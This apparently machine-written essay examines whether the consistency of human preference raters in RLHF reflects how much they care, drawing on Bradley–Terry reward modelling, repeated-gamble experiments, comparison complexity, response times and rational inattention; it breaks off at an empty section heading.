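# Whether a preference rater's choice consistency reflects how much they care

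## How consistent choices become larger rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers mostly use it on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, to make them more helpful or less harmful after their initial training. Raters (many papers call them annotators) read two responses to the same question and pick the better one. The developers fit a scoring program to many such picks and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The method grew out of research that two groups began independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Part of its appeal is that most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

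A pick shows which response a rater preferred, but not how much the rater cared. The fitted scores still put some responses further ahead than others, and the size of these gaps depends largely on how consistently raters made the same choice. A rater who chooses consistently therefore moves the scores more than one who wavers. This seems fair if consistent raters care most, but less fair if they are just better rested or are using a simple rule to get through the task.

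### From picks to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources because political positions can change. The user preferred the second, longer answer. The choice alone doesn't show whether the user knew who held the office, liked the caution, or tends to choose longer answers.

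A reward model turns such picks into numbers. Developers usually take a language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a component that outputs a single number, the learned reward. They then adjust the network so that the responses raters picked get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference between their scores, or equivalently:

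P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. A score difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing x, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Because the probabilities depend only on score differences, adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. This is why *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the scores as identifiable only up to an additive constant.

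Fitting the model means working out reward differences from how often raters choose each option. If raters compare x and y 100 times and pick x 73 times, the reward difference that makes those choices most likely is ln(73/27), or about 1. If they pick x 98 times, it is ln(98/2), or about 3.9. If they pick x every time, a larger difference always fits better, so only the limits of the network and its training keep the difference finite. The raters who split 98 to 2 may care no more about the outcome than those who split 73 to 27, but their fitted reward difference is almost four times as large.

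Real datasets rarely contain 100 labels for one pair. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard training has to infer preference strength from how the network generalizes between comparisons. If raters nearly always prefer answers that cite a source, across thousands of different questions, the network will learn a large reward for citing sources. If they prefer them 60% of the time, it will learn a small one. In the paper's simulations, where the true utilities are known, ordinary Bradley–Terry training on 50 comparisons produced score differences whose sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 with the true ones, which makes them informative but rough.

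In the last stage of RLHF, developers train the language model to raise the learned reward, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when this penalty is weak, a small reward difference can shift a large share of the model's responses. An error in weighing raters against each other can therefore look minor in the reward scores but have a large effect on the finished system.

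### A slope for each rater

The formula above treats raters as interchangeable. In practice, as Liu and colleagues note, they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common repair is to give each rater a slope, β:

P(x over y) = σ(β·d)

Here d is the utility gap, or how much better x is than y for that rater, and β is how steeply the rater's choice probability responds to the gap. A rater with β = 0 picks either option with equal probability. As β grows, the rater gets closer to always picking the better option, however small its advantage. Different literatures call β rationality, precision, scale or inverse temperature. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many developers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everybody. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward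 Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) include a noise scale in their model of the rater but fix it at 1 for simplicity.

β and d enter the formula only as a product. A steep chooser with β = 2 and a gap of d = 0.5 and a noisy chooser with β = 0.5 and a gap of d = 2 both pick x 73% of the time, because β·d = 1 for each. A researcher who asked each of them the question a thousand times still couldn't tell which one had the larger gap.

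Asking about more pairs doesn't help either, because doubling all of a rater's utility gaps and halving the slope leaves every choice probability the same. The choices do reveal the relative sizes of one rater's own gaps, for instance that the step from z to y matters three times as much to this person as the step from y to x, but only if the slope stays constant from question to question. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets the slope β vary with the pair being compared, reasonably, since a person can be expert on some questions and know little about others. If β can vary without restriction, the choices no longer reveal even the relative sizes.

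Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this, because some of the simplest are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine. Another, about as simple as the sensible explanation, is that the person wants the opposite and pursues it backwards. In the notation above, (−β)·(−d) equals β·d. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring preferences from behaviour needs assumptions they cannot get from the behaviour itself.

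They regard multiplying a reward function by a positive constant as a harmless ambiguity because it doesn't change the order of the options. That seems right for a single person, but when someone has to add up several people's rewards, the constants determine whose preferences prevail.

Every way of separating β from d relies on something outside the choices. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, assume that all raters share one utility function. Every rater then has the same d for a given pair, so a rater whose log-odds are eight times another's must have eight times the β. The argument is valid, but the assumption rules out the possibility that one rater cares more than another. It also fits awkwardly with the 23% to 37% disagreement rates between annotators and researchers that the paper cites from three well-known RLHF projects.

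Ghosal and colleagues instead tell people which reward to pursue, so the researchers know d and can estimate β from a small number of responses (in their experiments, five for each of four assigned rewards). They found that assuming too steep a slope damages the learned reward more than assuming one that is too shallow. This procedure measures how consistently people pursue an assigned goal, and they may be more or less consistent about their own tastes.

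Response times are another candidate, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. But some people answer every question quickly. The *ResponseRank* method therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from a single rater. This is a sensible way to learn which of a rater's preferences are strong, but it doesn't help compare the strength of preferences between raters. Statisticians who analyse health surveys have a similar dispute over whether they can separate "scale" from "taste".

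### How often a rater repeats an answer

Repeat consistency is the rate at which a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and it can be calculated from the choice probability. Suppose a rater chooses between x and y on two independent occasions and picks x with probability p each time. The rater picks x both times with probability p² and y both times with probability (1 − p)², so repeat consistency is p² + (1 − p)².

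| β·d | Chance of picking the preferred option | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The measure is quite insensitive when β·d is small. A rater with β·d = 0.5 chooses the preferred option 62% of the time but repeats an answer only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. A researcher would need about 1,100 repeated pairs to put that 53% two standard errors above 50%. A rater who remembers the earlier answer and sticks to it will also look more consistent than the formula predicts.

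Asking people the same question twice provides information that single votes lack. Halpern and colleagues describe two populations that one comparison per person cannot distinguish. In one, everybody is indifferent between x and y, and in the other, half the people strongly prefer x and half strongly prefer y. Each response gets half the votes in both populations. If everyone is asked twice, the indifferent people repeat their choice about half the time, while those with strong preferences almost always do. But repeat agreement depends only on p, which depends only on β·d, so repetition distinguishes a large product from a small one without showing which factor made it large.

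### One steady rater and several waverers

In a small hypothetical group, rater A prefers x with β·d = 4 and picks it 98.2% of the time. Each of the other raters, the Bs, prefers y with β·d = 0.5, and so picks y 62.2% of the time and x 37.8%. Every rater labels the pair equally often, and every label counts the same.

With one A and three Bs, x receives (98.2 + 3 × 37.8)/4 = 52.9% of the picks. The learned reward puts x ahead by about 0.11, although three of the four people prefer y. Adding a fourth B lowers x's share to 49.8%, so y narrowly wins.

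This happens because an inconsistent rater's votes partly cancel out. Out of 100 picks, A gives x a net lead of about 96, while each B gives y a net lead of about 24, so A counts for nearly four Bs. A's extra influence comes from pooling the votes, without anyone assigning it, though some algorithms also add an explicit reliability weight that makes a steady rater's labels count for more. If all four raters voted once and without noise, y would win three to one.

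Two accounts fit these data. Everyone may have the same slope, with A caring eight times as much as each B, or everyone may care equally, with A's slope eight times as steep as each B's. For each account, the table compares the pooled vote with the total benefit of choosing x over y, counting a B's utility gap as one unit.

| Number of Bs | Share of picks for x | Total benefit of x if A cares 8 times as much | Total benefit of x if all care equally |
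|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | +7 | 0 |
| 2 | 57.9% | +6 | −1 |
| 3 | 52.9% | +5 | −2 |
| 4 | 49.8% | +4 | −3 |
| 8 | 44.5% | 0 | −7 |

If A cares eight times as much, then A would lose eight units if the group of four chose y, and the three Bs would gain three units in total. A's extra influence is then justified for anyone who wants the largest total benefit. It is even too small, because the pooled vote turns against A when there are four Bs, while A's stake outweighs theirs until there are eight.

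If everyone cares equally, choosing x gives A one unit and takes one from each of the three Bs. The Bs waver for some other reason, perhaps because they are tired or find the responses hard to compare, and their wavering does not make their loss any smaller. A's consistency is a good reason to be confident about what A prefers, but not to let A's preference outweigh three others of the same size, as the pooled vote does.

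Intermediate accounts fit just as well. With three Bs, x has the greater total benefit only if A's gap is more than three times each B's, and the picks are compatible with any ratio. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote, regardless of intensity, would always choose y and see no merit in A's extra influence. The total-benefit standard is common in this literature, but Halpern and colleagues also discuss more egalitarian rules, which favour responses with broad approval over ones that please some people at the expense of others.

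They also show that part of the problem remains even when every slope is the same. Unless choice probability rises linearly with the utility gap, two populations can produce identical shares on a single pair and still differ in total benefit. The S-shaped curve flattens near its ends, so raising A's β·d from 4 to 8 would add less than two percentage points to A's support for x. This flattening is why A counts for nearly four Bs rather than eight.

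Keeping track of individuals would help because, under the Bradley–Terry model, many repeated comparisons from a single set of utilities would recover those utilities up to a constant, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). But the same paper also considers anonymous data in which a user may contribute only one comparison, which makes it impossible to tell the As from the Bs. Developers then fit a compromise that depends on how they sampled raters and which loss function they chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point to argue against reading the result as a neutral "human preference".

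### The case for treating steepness as caring

Some economists would reject the distinction between the two accounts. Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, could serve as a common unit for comparing people's utilities. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) defend this idea in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. Psychologists typically set the threshold at 75% correct detection, which corresponds to a β·d of about 1.1 on the Bradley–Terry curve. A's preference for x then spans about 3.6 just noticeable differences and each B's preference for y spans less than half of one, so by this measure A's preference really is eight times as strong.

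One of their examples is a reserved parking space. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres and every step, while a healthy driver may notice neither, and most people agree that the disabled driver should have the space. Their formal argument starts from the axiom that when a change affects only one person, society should rank the outcomes as that person does and ignore any difference that person cannot discern. From this they derive a rule that divides each person's utility by that person's detection threshold and adds up the results.

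The parking example is persuasive because noticing the distance and suffering from it go together, but a rater judging text can notice a flaw without being bothered by it. A copy editor will spot a misplaced comma that a casual reader misses, and will pick the cleaner response nearly every time, perhaps without minding the comma much. Argenziano and Gilboa note that one can multiply a person's utilities and threshold by the same number without changing any choice, which is the β·d problem in different notation. Their axiom resolves this by assumption, so their argument is only as strong as the axiom. They also grant that counting noticeable differences looks counterintuitive in some cases. As a general theory of whose preferences should count for more, their approach seems to give too much weight to people who notice small differences.

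### Four things that go by the name of consistency

Besides repeat consistency, researchers also use "consistency" to mean transitivity, the absence of cycles such as choosing x over y, y over z and then z over x. Noise alone produces cycles. A rater who flips coins will produce one in a quarter of all triples, and a rater with β·d = 1 between neighbouring options will produce one in about 13%. But a rater could also repeat the same cycle every time, for example by judging one pair on accuracy and another on tone. That rater would have perfect repeat consistency and no coherent ranking.

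A group's pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the pooled picks favour the first response over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Fitting each of these majorities requires a score difference of ln 2. Differences around a loop must sum to zero, but these sum to 3 ln 2, so no set of scores can fit all three.

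A third meaning of consistency is agreement with other raters. In the invented group, A has by far the highest repeat consistency, at 96%, but agrees with any given B only 38% of the time, while two Bs agree 53% of the time. Based on the same picks, a developer would promote A if they rewarded repeat consistency but demote A if they rewarded agreement.

People also call a rater consistent when their judgments vary little across similar items, such as different wordings of the same answer. Language models produce many such near-duplicates. Low variance across them may mean that the rater is judging the substance rather than the wording, or that the rater is not reading closely enough to notice a difference that matters. A careful rater who does notice it can show high variance.

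A rater may choose consistently because they care a great deal, know the subject, pay attention, are decisive by temperament, or are satisficing (giving answers that are good enough to finish the task) by following a fixed rule. Their choices may be inconsistent because the options are nearly equal, little is at stake, they are distracted or sleepy, they have no ranking of the two options, or they have strong feelings on both sides.

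## The same gamble offered twice: consistency and the size of the utility gap

Economists have been offering people the same gamble twice since the 1950s. Gambles suit these experiments because a few amounts of money and their probabilities describe each option completely. Researchers can also pay out one choice at random, which gives people a reason to choose what they want. In the notation σ(β·d), these experiments keep the person fixed and vary the utility gap d from pair to pair. If the person's slope β stays roughly constant, they should choose more consistently when the gap is larger.

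### Estimating the gap on other choices

This is hard to test because nobody can observe a utility gap directly. Researchers estimate it from choices, usually with methods that assume people switch more when the gap is small. If a researcher fits utilities to a set of choices and then plots those same choices against the fitted gaps, a rising curve can appear even when people chose at random.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) avoid this by estimating the utility gap from one set of choices and testing it on another. First, 103 students in Zurich chose once between the lotteries in each of 20 pairs. The researchers used these choices to estimate each student's attitude to risk, assuming a standard utility curve, u(x) = 1 − e^(−rx), where a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. They then used the estimates to calculate the gap in expected utility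 between the lotteries in each of 37 other pairs. The students saw each of these 37 pairs four times, with the repeats scattered among other pairs.

One of the 37 pairs shows why the estimate has to be made separately for each person. The first lottery pays 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, and the second pays 32, 45, 45 or 56. Someone who cares only about the average payoff values them at 50 and 44.5 tokens and prefers the first. For someone with r = 0.01, the lotteries are worth as much as guaranteed payments of 42 and 44 tokens, which is close to a tie. With r = 0.02, they are worth 35 and 44, and the second lottery is clearly better.

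All but three students switched on at least one pair, but in 81% of student-pair combinations, the student picked the same lottery all four times. The switching rate was 1.5% on two pairs with very large utility gaps, 50% on four pairs with very small gaps, and 16% on the 30 pairs that the researchers had added to cover the range in between. Across the 37 pairs, the average gap and the average consistency had a correlation of 0.71.

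The link is much weaker for a single student and a single pair, where the estimated gap explains only about 5% of the variation in consistency. Some of this is measurement error, since four answers can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, and 20 choices give only a rough estimate of a student's attitude to risk. But a developer inferring the strength of one rater's preference from repeated answers would have the same problem, usually with fewer repeats.

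Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, controlled the order of trials in two experiments and found strong evidence that it made no difference to consistency. This suggests that people switch because of noise inside the person rather than because of the question they saw just before. They also found that people came to agree more with their own earlier choices without choosing the option with the higher average payout any more often. So people can become more consistent just by answering again.

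### Switching on purpose

People may switch for reasons other than noise. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries, with three repeats of each question spread far apart and unannounced. Ninety percent of the students switched on at least one question. The researchers later asked seven of the ten questions again, three times in a row, and 71% of the students still switched even though they had been told in advance about the repeats.

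Neither forgetting nor fresh thought can explain the switching. On the questions where people switched most, the median student took 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Switching also didn't spread the risk over several payouts, because the researchers paid for only one decision from these parts of the experiment. Yet of the 52 switchers whose explanations two coders classified identically, 41 said they had switched deliberately. About 70% of the deliberate switchers talked about hedging, diversifying or how risky the options were. When payments were ten times larger, half of a separate group of 26 students still switched.

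Economists call this deliberate randomization, and it can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a person has two ways of valuing money and is cautious enough to judge every option by whichever gives the lower value. One lottery is worth $3 by the first valuation and $2 by the second, and the other lottery is worth $2 and $3. Each lottery on its own then counts as $2. A coin flip between them is worth something between $2 and $3 by both valuations, so this person prefers the coin flip to either lottery. (Another reason for mixing is that people may be unable to rank the options at all.)

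If this is why raters waver, σ(β·d) is the wrong model of their choices. A 50–50 split would reflect a considered wish for some chance of each option, and the rater might have thought harder about the pair than someone who always picked the same side.

Agranov and Ortoleva also report that the size of the utility gap did little to predict switching once they controlled for whether a question was "hard", meaning that it had no obvious winner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have a convincing reply on this point. The average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva had also designed the questions using a pilot, in which people answered the easy ones quickly and mostly in the same way. The label "hard" was therefore already close to a measure of the gap, so the gap itself could add little to the prediction. When the Zurich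 experiment included intermediate gaps, the size of the gap predicted switching well.

The Zurich students also did a second task, which tests deliberate randomization more directly. For each of the 37 pairs, they could choose an urn with any mix of four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. This let them set the chance of getting a given lottery at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the same proportions that four repeated choices can produce. Students chose a mix of both lotteries in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. If they had switched between lotteries earlier to get this mix, the proportions in the two tasks should match. They matched in 15% of the 945 cases.

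Requiring an exact match is a little too strict, because someone who wanted 50–50 odds and tossed a mental coin each time would pick each lottery exactly twice only 37.5% of the time. Even allowing for this, if students were mixing deliberately, about 40% of the cases should match, well above 15%. In 581 of the 945 cases, the student had picked the same lottery all four times.

Both sides are probably right about different situations. When repeats are far apart, switching is mostly noise that grows as the utility gap shrinks. When people know that the same question is coming three times, many hedge. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept Agranov and Ortoleva's evidence for this, but note that announcing the repeats may have hinted that switching was expected. Ordinary preference labelling looks more like the first situation, but a developer who repeats questions to check on raters could lead them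 to hedge or, conversely, to try to be consistent. In a further experiment with 221 people online, 90% noticed the repeated pairs, and 84% of those who noticed said they had tried to be consistent.

People also pick an explicit coin flip less often than the hedging explanation might suggest. In the same online experiment, they took it 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. In another experiment, 225 people learned on half the trials that a tax would halve every prize, which shrinks the utility gap under most plausible assumptions about how people value money. With the tax, free coin flips rose from 4.7% to 5.5% of decisions. The change is in the predicted direction and comes from manipulating the gap directly rather than from a correlation, but it is small.

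### Pairs that are easy to compare

One pair in these experiments offers a choice between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103. The difference was worth 25 cents at Agranov and Ortoleva's exchange rate, and presumably nobody cared much about it, yet none of their 80 students switched. In Zurich, 4 of 103 did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this almost perfect consistency would imply a very large utility gap.

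The obvious explanation is that the comparison is trivial. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turn this into a general theory. In their model, how reliably people pick the better option depends on the utility gap divided by how different the options are, feature by feature:

ratio = |U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

Here xₖ is the amount of feature k that option x has, and wₖ is how much a unit of that feature is worth. The top of the fraction is the net advantage of one option. The bottom is the sum of the advantages on both sides, without cancellation. If one option is at least as good on every feature, the top and bottom are equal and the ratio is 1. If large advantages on each side nearly cancel, the ratio is close to 0.

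Their example compares three phone plans. Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte of data, plan B costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan C costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, A and B both come to $50.16 and C comes to $61.46, so A and B beat C by the same $11.30. One can see almost at a glance that A beats C, because A's monthly fee is only 5 cents higher, and the ratio is 0.99. Seeing that B beats C requires weighing a monthly fee that is $21.05 higher against data charges that are $32.35 lower, and the ratio is 0.21.

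The phone plans also make a good test because the researchers can set the gap. They told participants how much data a hypothetical customer used and paid them according to how much money they saved the customer, so the better plan didn't depend on personal taste. Each participant made 50 choices, with 10 of the problems shown twice, and the experiment used 662 problems in all. When one plan was better on nearly everything, people contradicted themselves about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, they did so more than four times as often, even when the researchers controlled for the exact difference in cost. People also took longer over the low-ratio problems, felt less sure of their answers and made more mistakes.

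Shubatt and Yang found the same pattern in 1,097 choices between payments at different dates, where inconsistency again rose about fourfold from around 5%. In an existing dataset of nearly 10,000 lottery problems, it rose from 16% to nearly 30%. The control for the utility gap is weaker in these two domains because they had to estimate the gap, which they didn't have to do for the phone plans. They assigned problems to people at random, so differences between people can't explain the pattern either.

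This undermines the assumption that one person's slope stays constant from question to question. If two chatbot answers are identical except for a typo in one, raters will pick the clean one almost every time. If one answer is much more accurate and the other much friendlier, the same raters may choose less consistently, even if the accurate one is much better overall. A reward model fitted to their choices would then tend to exaggerate the value of small improvements that involve no trade-off and underrate large ones that do. This follows directly from the phone-plan result, but nobody in the lottery literature has tested it on chatbot answers.

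### What response time adds

People also answer more slowly when the gap is small, and psychologists have a standard account of why. In the drift-diffusion model, a person deciding between x and y collects noisy evidence moment by moment and keeps a running total. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate v = α·d, where d is the utility gap and α is how efficiently the person turns the gap into evidence. The person chooses x when the total reaches a threshold b, and y when it reaches −b. In the continuous version of the model, with noise of unit variance:

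P(x over y) = σ(2b·v), and mean decision time = (b/v)·tanh(b·v)

The first formula is the choice rule σ(β·d) again, with β = 2bα, so a steep slope partly reflects caution (b), the habit of waiting for more evidence. A quick decider with b = 1 and v = 1 and a cautious one with b = 2 and v = 0.5 both pick x 88% of the time, so their choices alone can't distinguish them. But the cautious one takes four times as long on average, and with the second formula one can work out both b and v from choices and times together.

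Response times can even reverse a conclusion drawn from choices. Suppose someone's feelings fluctuate so that x seems better than y by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and worse by 3 units on the other 40%. This person usually picks x, although y is better on average by 0.6 units. Their choices of y will be noticeably faster, which is a clue that the difference is larger on those occasions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer built on this idea in 2021 to infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

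The drift v still has the same ambiguity, though, because it is the product α·d. We can tell from response times whether a rater is consistent out of caution, but not whether the rater cares a lot or just sees the difference clearly.

Real response times also include reading, moving the mouse and getting used to the task. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people took a median of 10 seconds the first time they saw a hard question and 4 seconds for an easy one. On the same hard question, however, people who switched generally took no longer than those who didn't, so response times helped identify close questions but were little help in predicting who would switch.

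### Ranking a rater's answers by speed

The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues, which compares response times only within groups such as one rater's answers, uses them to train reward models. Within a group it sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and treats this as a ranking from the strongest preference to the weakest. At the bottom it adds an artificial entry with a fixed strength of zero. It then adjusts the reward model so that the differences in reward, s, make the ranking likely. The chance that comparison j comes next in the ranking is

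exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

where the sum runs over everything not yet ranked, including the zero entry. Since every comparison has to finish above zero, the preferred response gets the higher reward, and since faster comparisons have to finish above slower ones, they get larger differences. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry rule.

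ResponseRank handles differences in speed by using only the order of the response times. If one annotator takes exactly three times as long as another over everything, their rankings are the same. This also removes any difference in how much the two annotators care. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues gave each group its own random speed and found that ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61 to 83% of the data. Performance fell markedly when they shuffled the response times, so the timing contributed to the result.

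The method performed poorly with real response times. The researchers tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses, with four workers judging each pair. A likely reason for the poor result is that the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, fill in categories and write justifications, which lengthened the recorded times. Using the workers' own ratings of strength ("slight" or "clear") gained only 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, a difference that could easily be chance.

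Using agreement among the four workers did work. It gained 3 points on the same test and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly each person feels, since four people who all slightly prefer the same response agree completely, while four with strong but opposed preferences do not. The gain shows that reward models improve when training takes into account which comparisons are clear-cut. It doesn't support inferring how strongly an individual feels from how fast they choose.

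### Choices against stated values

A researcher could also ask people how much a lottery is worth to them in dollars. Their answers would measure the utility gap without using consistency, so they could serve as an independent check if they reflect the same preferences as the choices.

For fifty years the evidence suggested that the consistency of people's choices doesn't reflect how much they care. People often choose a safe lottery over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) collected 323 earlier experiments of this type and found that in 72% of them, more people chose the safe option than their valuations implied. Many researchers have concluded from such results that people make up their preferences as they go along and have no stable ones.

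O'Donoghue and colleagues show that noise alone can produce much of this pattern. Suppose 80% of people prefer the safe lottery, and noise leads each person to contradict their preference 10% of the time when choosing and 40% of the time when stating values. Then 74% will choose the safe lottery but only 56% will value it more highly, even though their preferences are the same in both tasks. If the noise and the preferences are both symmetric and are independent of each other, the model predicts only that the two percentages will fall on the same side of 50%. Only 20% of the 323 experiments violate this prediction by more than chance would allow.

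They then turned to 424 further experiments in which the same people had both chosen and stated values. The results support the basic link between gap and choice. When the safer option paid less than the average person said it would have to, 36% chose it, and when it paid more, 65% did. The gap in this comparison comes from the values people stated, not from a model fitted to choices.

The individual data are less reassuring. Assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, the researchers could reject a single stable preference in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half. The normality assumption may be wrong, rather than the assumption that preferences are stable, and the tests can't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, a stated price is too unreliable to calibrate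 one person's consistency.

Shubatt and Yang offer one reason for the shakiness. In their experiments, people mostly chose safer lotteries, such as a 98% chance of $4.50, over long shots, such as a 23% chance of $19.50, but on average they put higher dollar values on the long shots. When other participants stated each lottery's value as an equivalent chance of winning $24, they valued the safer lotteries more highly. People give options values closer to the middle of the scale when the options are hard to compare with the units used, so the apparent strength of a preference depends partly on those units.

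### From one person's pairs to another person

For a single person, more consistent answers to repeated choices are decent evidence of a larger utility gap, as long as the pairs are about equally easy to compare and the person isn't hedging or trying to look consistent. The evidence is good for averages over many choices but poor for any single pair.

In an invented example, rater A gives the same answer to a repeated pair 95% of the time when the responses differ in accuracy and 60% of the time when they differ in tone. Rater B does so 75% and 55% of the time. Converting repeat consistency back into β·d gives about 3.6 and 1.0 for A, and 1.8 and 0.7 for B. If each rater has a constant slope, these estimates imply that accuracy matters 3.8 times as much as tone to A, and 2.7 times as much to B.

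A's 3.6 is twice B's 1.8, but this doesn't establish that A cares twice as much about accuracy. A's slope may be twice as steep instead, and nothing in the lottery experiments rules this out. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note the same ambiguity in other studies, where people who switch a lot may be noisier than others or closer to indifference. In their own experiment, half the students switched on six or more pairs and three never switched. All of them faced the same prizes, so it would be odd to conclude that those three wanted the money most.

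These experiments would therefore justify learning larger reward differences from the comparisons a given rater answers most consistently, but not giving A's labels more weight than B's, as ordinary pooled training does. A developer could stop consistent raters from dominating by rescaling each rater's reward differences to the same overall spread. But that assumes everyone cares equally, and the lotteries provide no evidence for that either.

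## Paying people more: whether higher stakes reduce noise

In the lottery experiments, β is just a number that differs from person to person. Economists theorize that it arises because people are unsure how good each option is, need effort to find out, and make more effort when more depends on the choice. If so, it is sensible to waver over a choice that hardly matters, and consistency could measure how much people care. Researchers can test this by raising the cash prizes and seeing whether people's choices become less noisy.

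### Buying attention

Economists call the theory rational inattention. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* applies it to a choice among a few options. A person starts with some beliefs about what each option is worth, studies the options in any way they like, and then picks the one that looks best. The model subtracts κ from the person's payoff for each unit of information, measured as the expected fall in their uncertainty. This amount is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask. A rater comparing two chatbot answers might ask whether the first has its facts right, then whether the second does, and could stop at any point.

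Someone who pays for information this way will usually stop before reaching certainty, so some mistakes remain. Matějka and McKay prove that if the options look alike beforehand, the best strategy leads the person to choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = σ(s·d/κ)

Here d is how much better x is per unit of stakes, and s is how much is at stake, so the full utility gap is s·d. This is the Bradley–Terry curve with a slope of 1/κ, which is steeper for people for whom attention takes less effort.

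The table applies the formula to five invented raters who compare the same two responses, with d = 1.

| Rater | s | κ | s·d/κ | Picks the better response | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 61% |
| Cares twice as much | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 79% |
| Finds attention half as costly | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 79% |
| Cares twice as much, finds attention twice as costly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 61% |
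| Cares twice as much, finds attention four times as costly | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 62% | 53% |

Doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving the effort that attention takes. Matějka and McKay point out more generally that multiplying every payoff by a constant is equivalent to dividing the effort needed per unit of information by that constant. The last rater, who might be reading in a second language or at the end of a long shift, cares twice as much as the first but wavers more. So even if the theory is entirely correct, consistency measures how much raters care relative to each other only when attention takes them all the same effort.

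Higher stakes also may not reduce noise at all. In an earlier version of the theory, published by the economist Christopher Sims in 2003, a person has a fixed amount of attention. If such a person faces a single choice and all its payoffs double, they have no reason to behave differently, because they were already making the best use of their attention. Whether higher stakes reduce noise therefore depends on whether people have spare attention, and experiments are needed to find out.

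### How higher stakes can lower consistency

The formula above assumes that neither option looks better at first glance. Suppose instead that a rater knows from experience that the longer of two answers is better by one unit in 80% of pairs and worse by one unit in the other 20%. Matějka and McKay's more general formula, which allows for such prior beliefs, gives the following results if the rater studies each pair afresh.

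| s/κ | Picks the longer answer when it is better | Picks the shorter answer when it is better | Repeat agreement over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 98% | 47% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93% | 97% |

When s/κ is 1, reading the answers isn't worth the effort, so the rater picks the longer one every time and repeat agreement is 100%. With twice as much at stake, the rater starts to read, picks almost half of the good short answers, and contradicts an earlier choice on 12% of repeats. With four times as much at stake, repeat agreement rises to 97%, but it never returns to 100%.

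In this example, the rater is most consistent when they have the least at stake. Paying attention can take the same effort throughout, so this problem is separate from the one in the previous table. A developer who gave extra weight to perfect consistency would reward the rater for not reading, and the reward model would learn to favour longer responses.

### A month's income for a right answer

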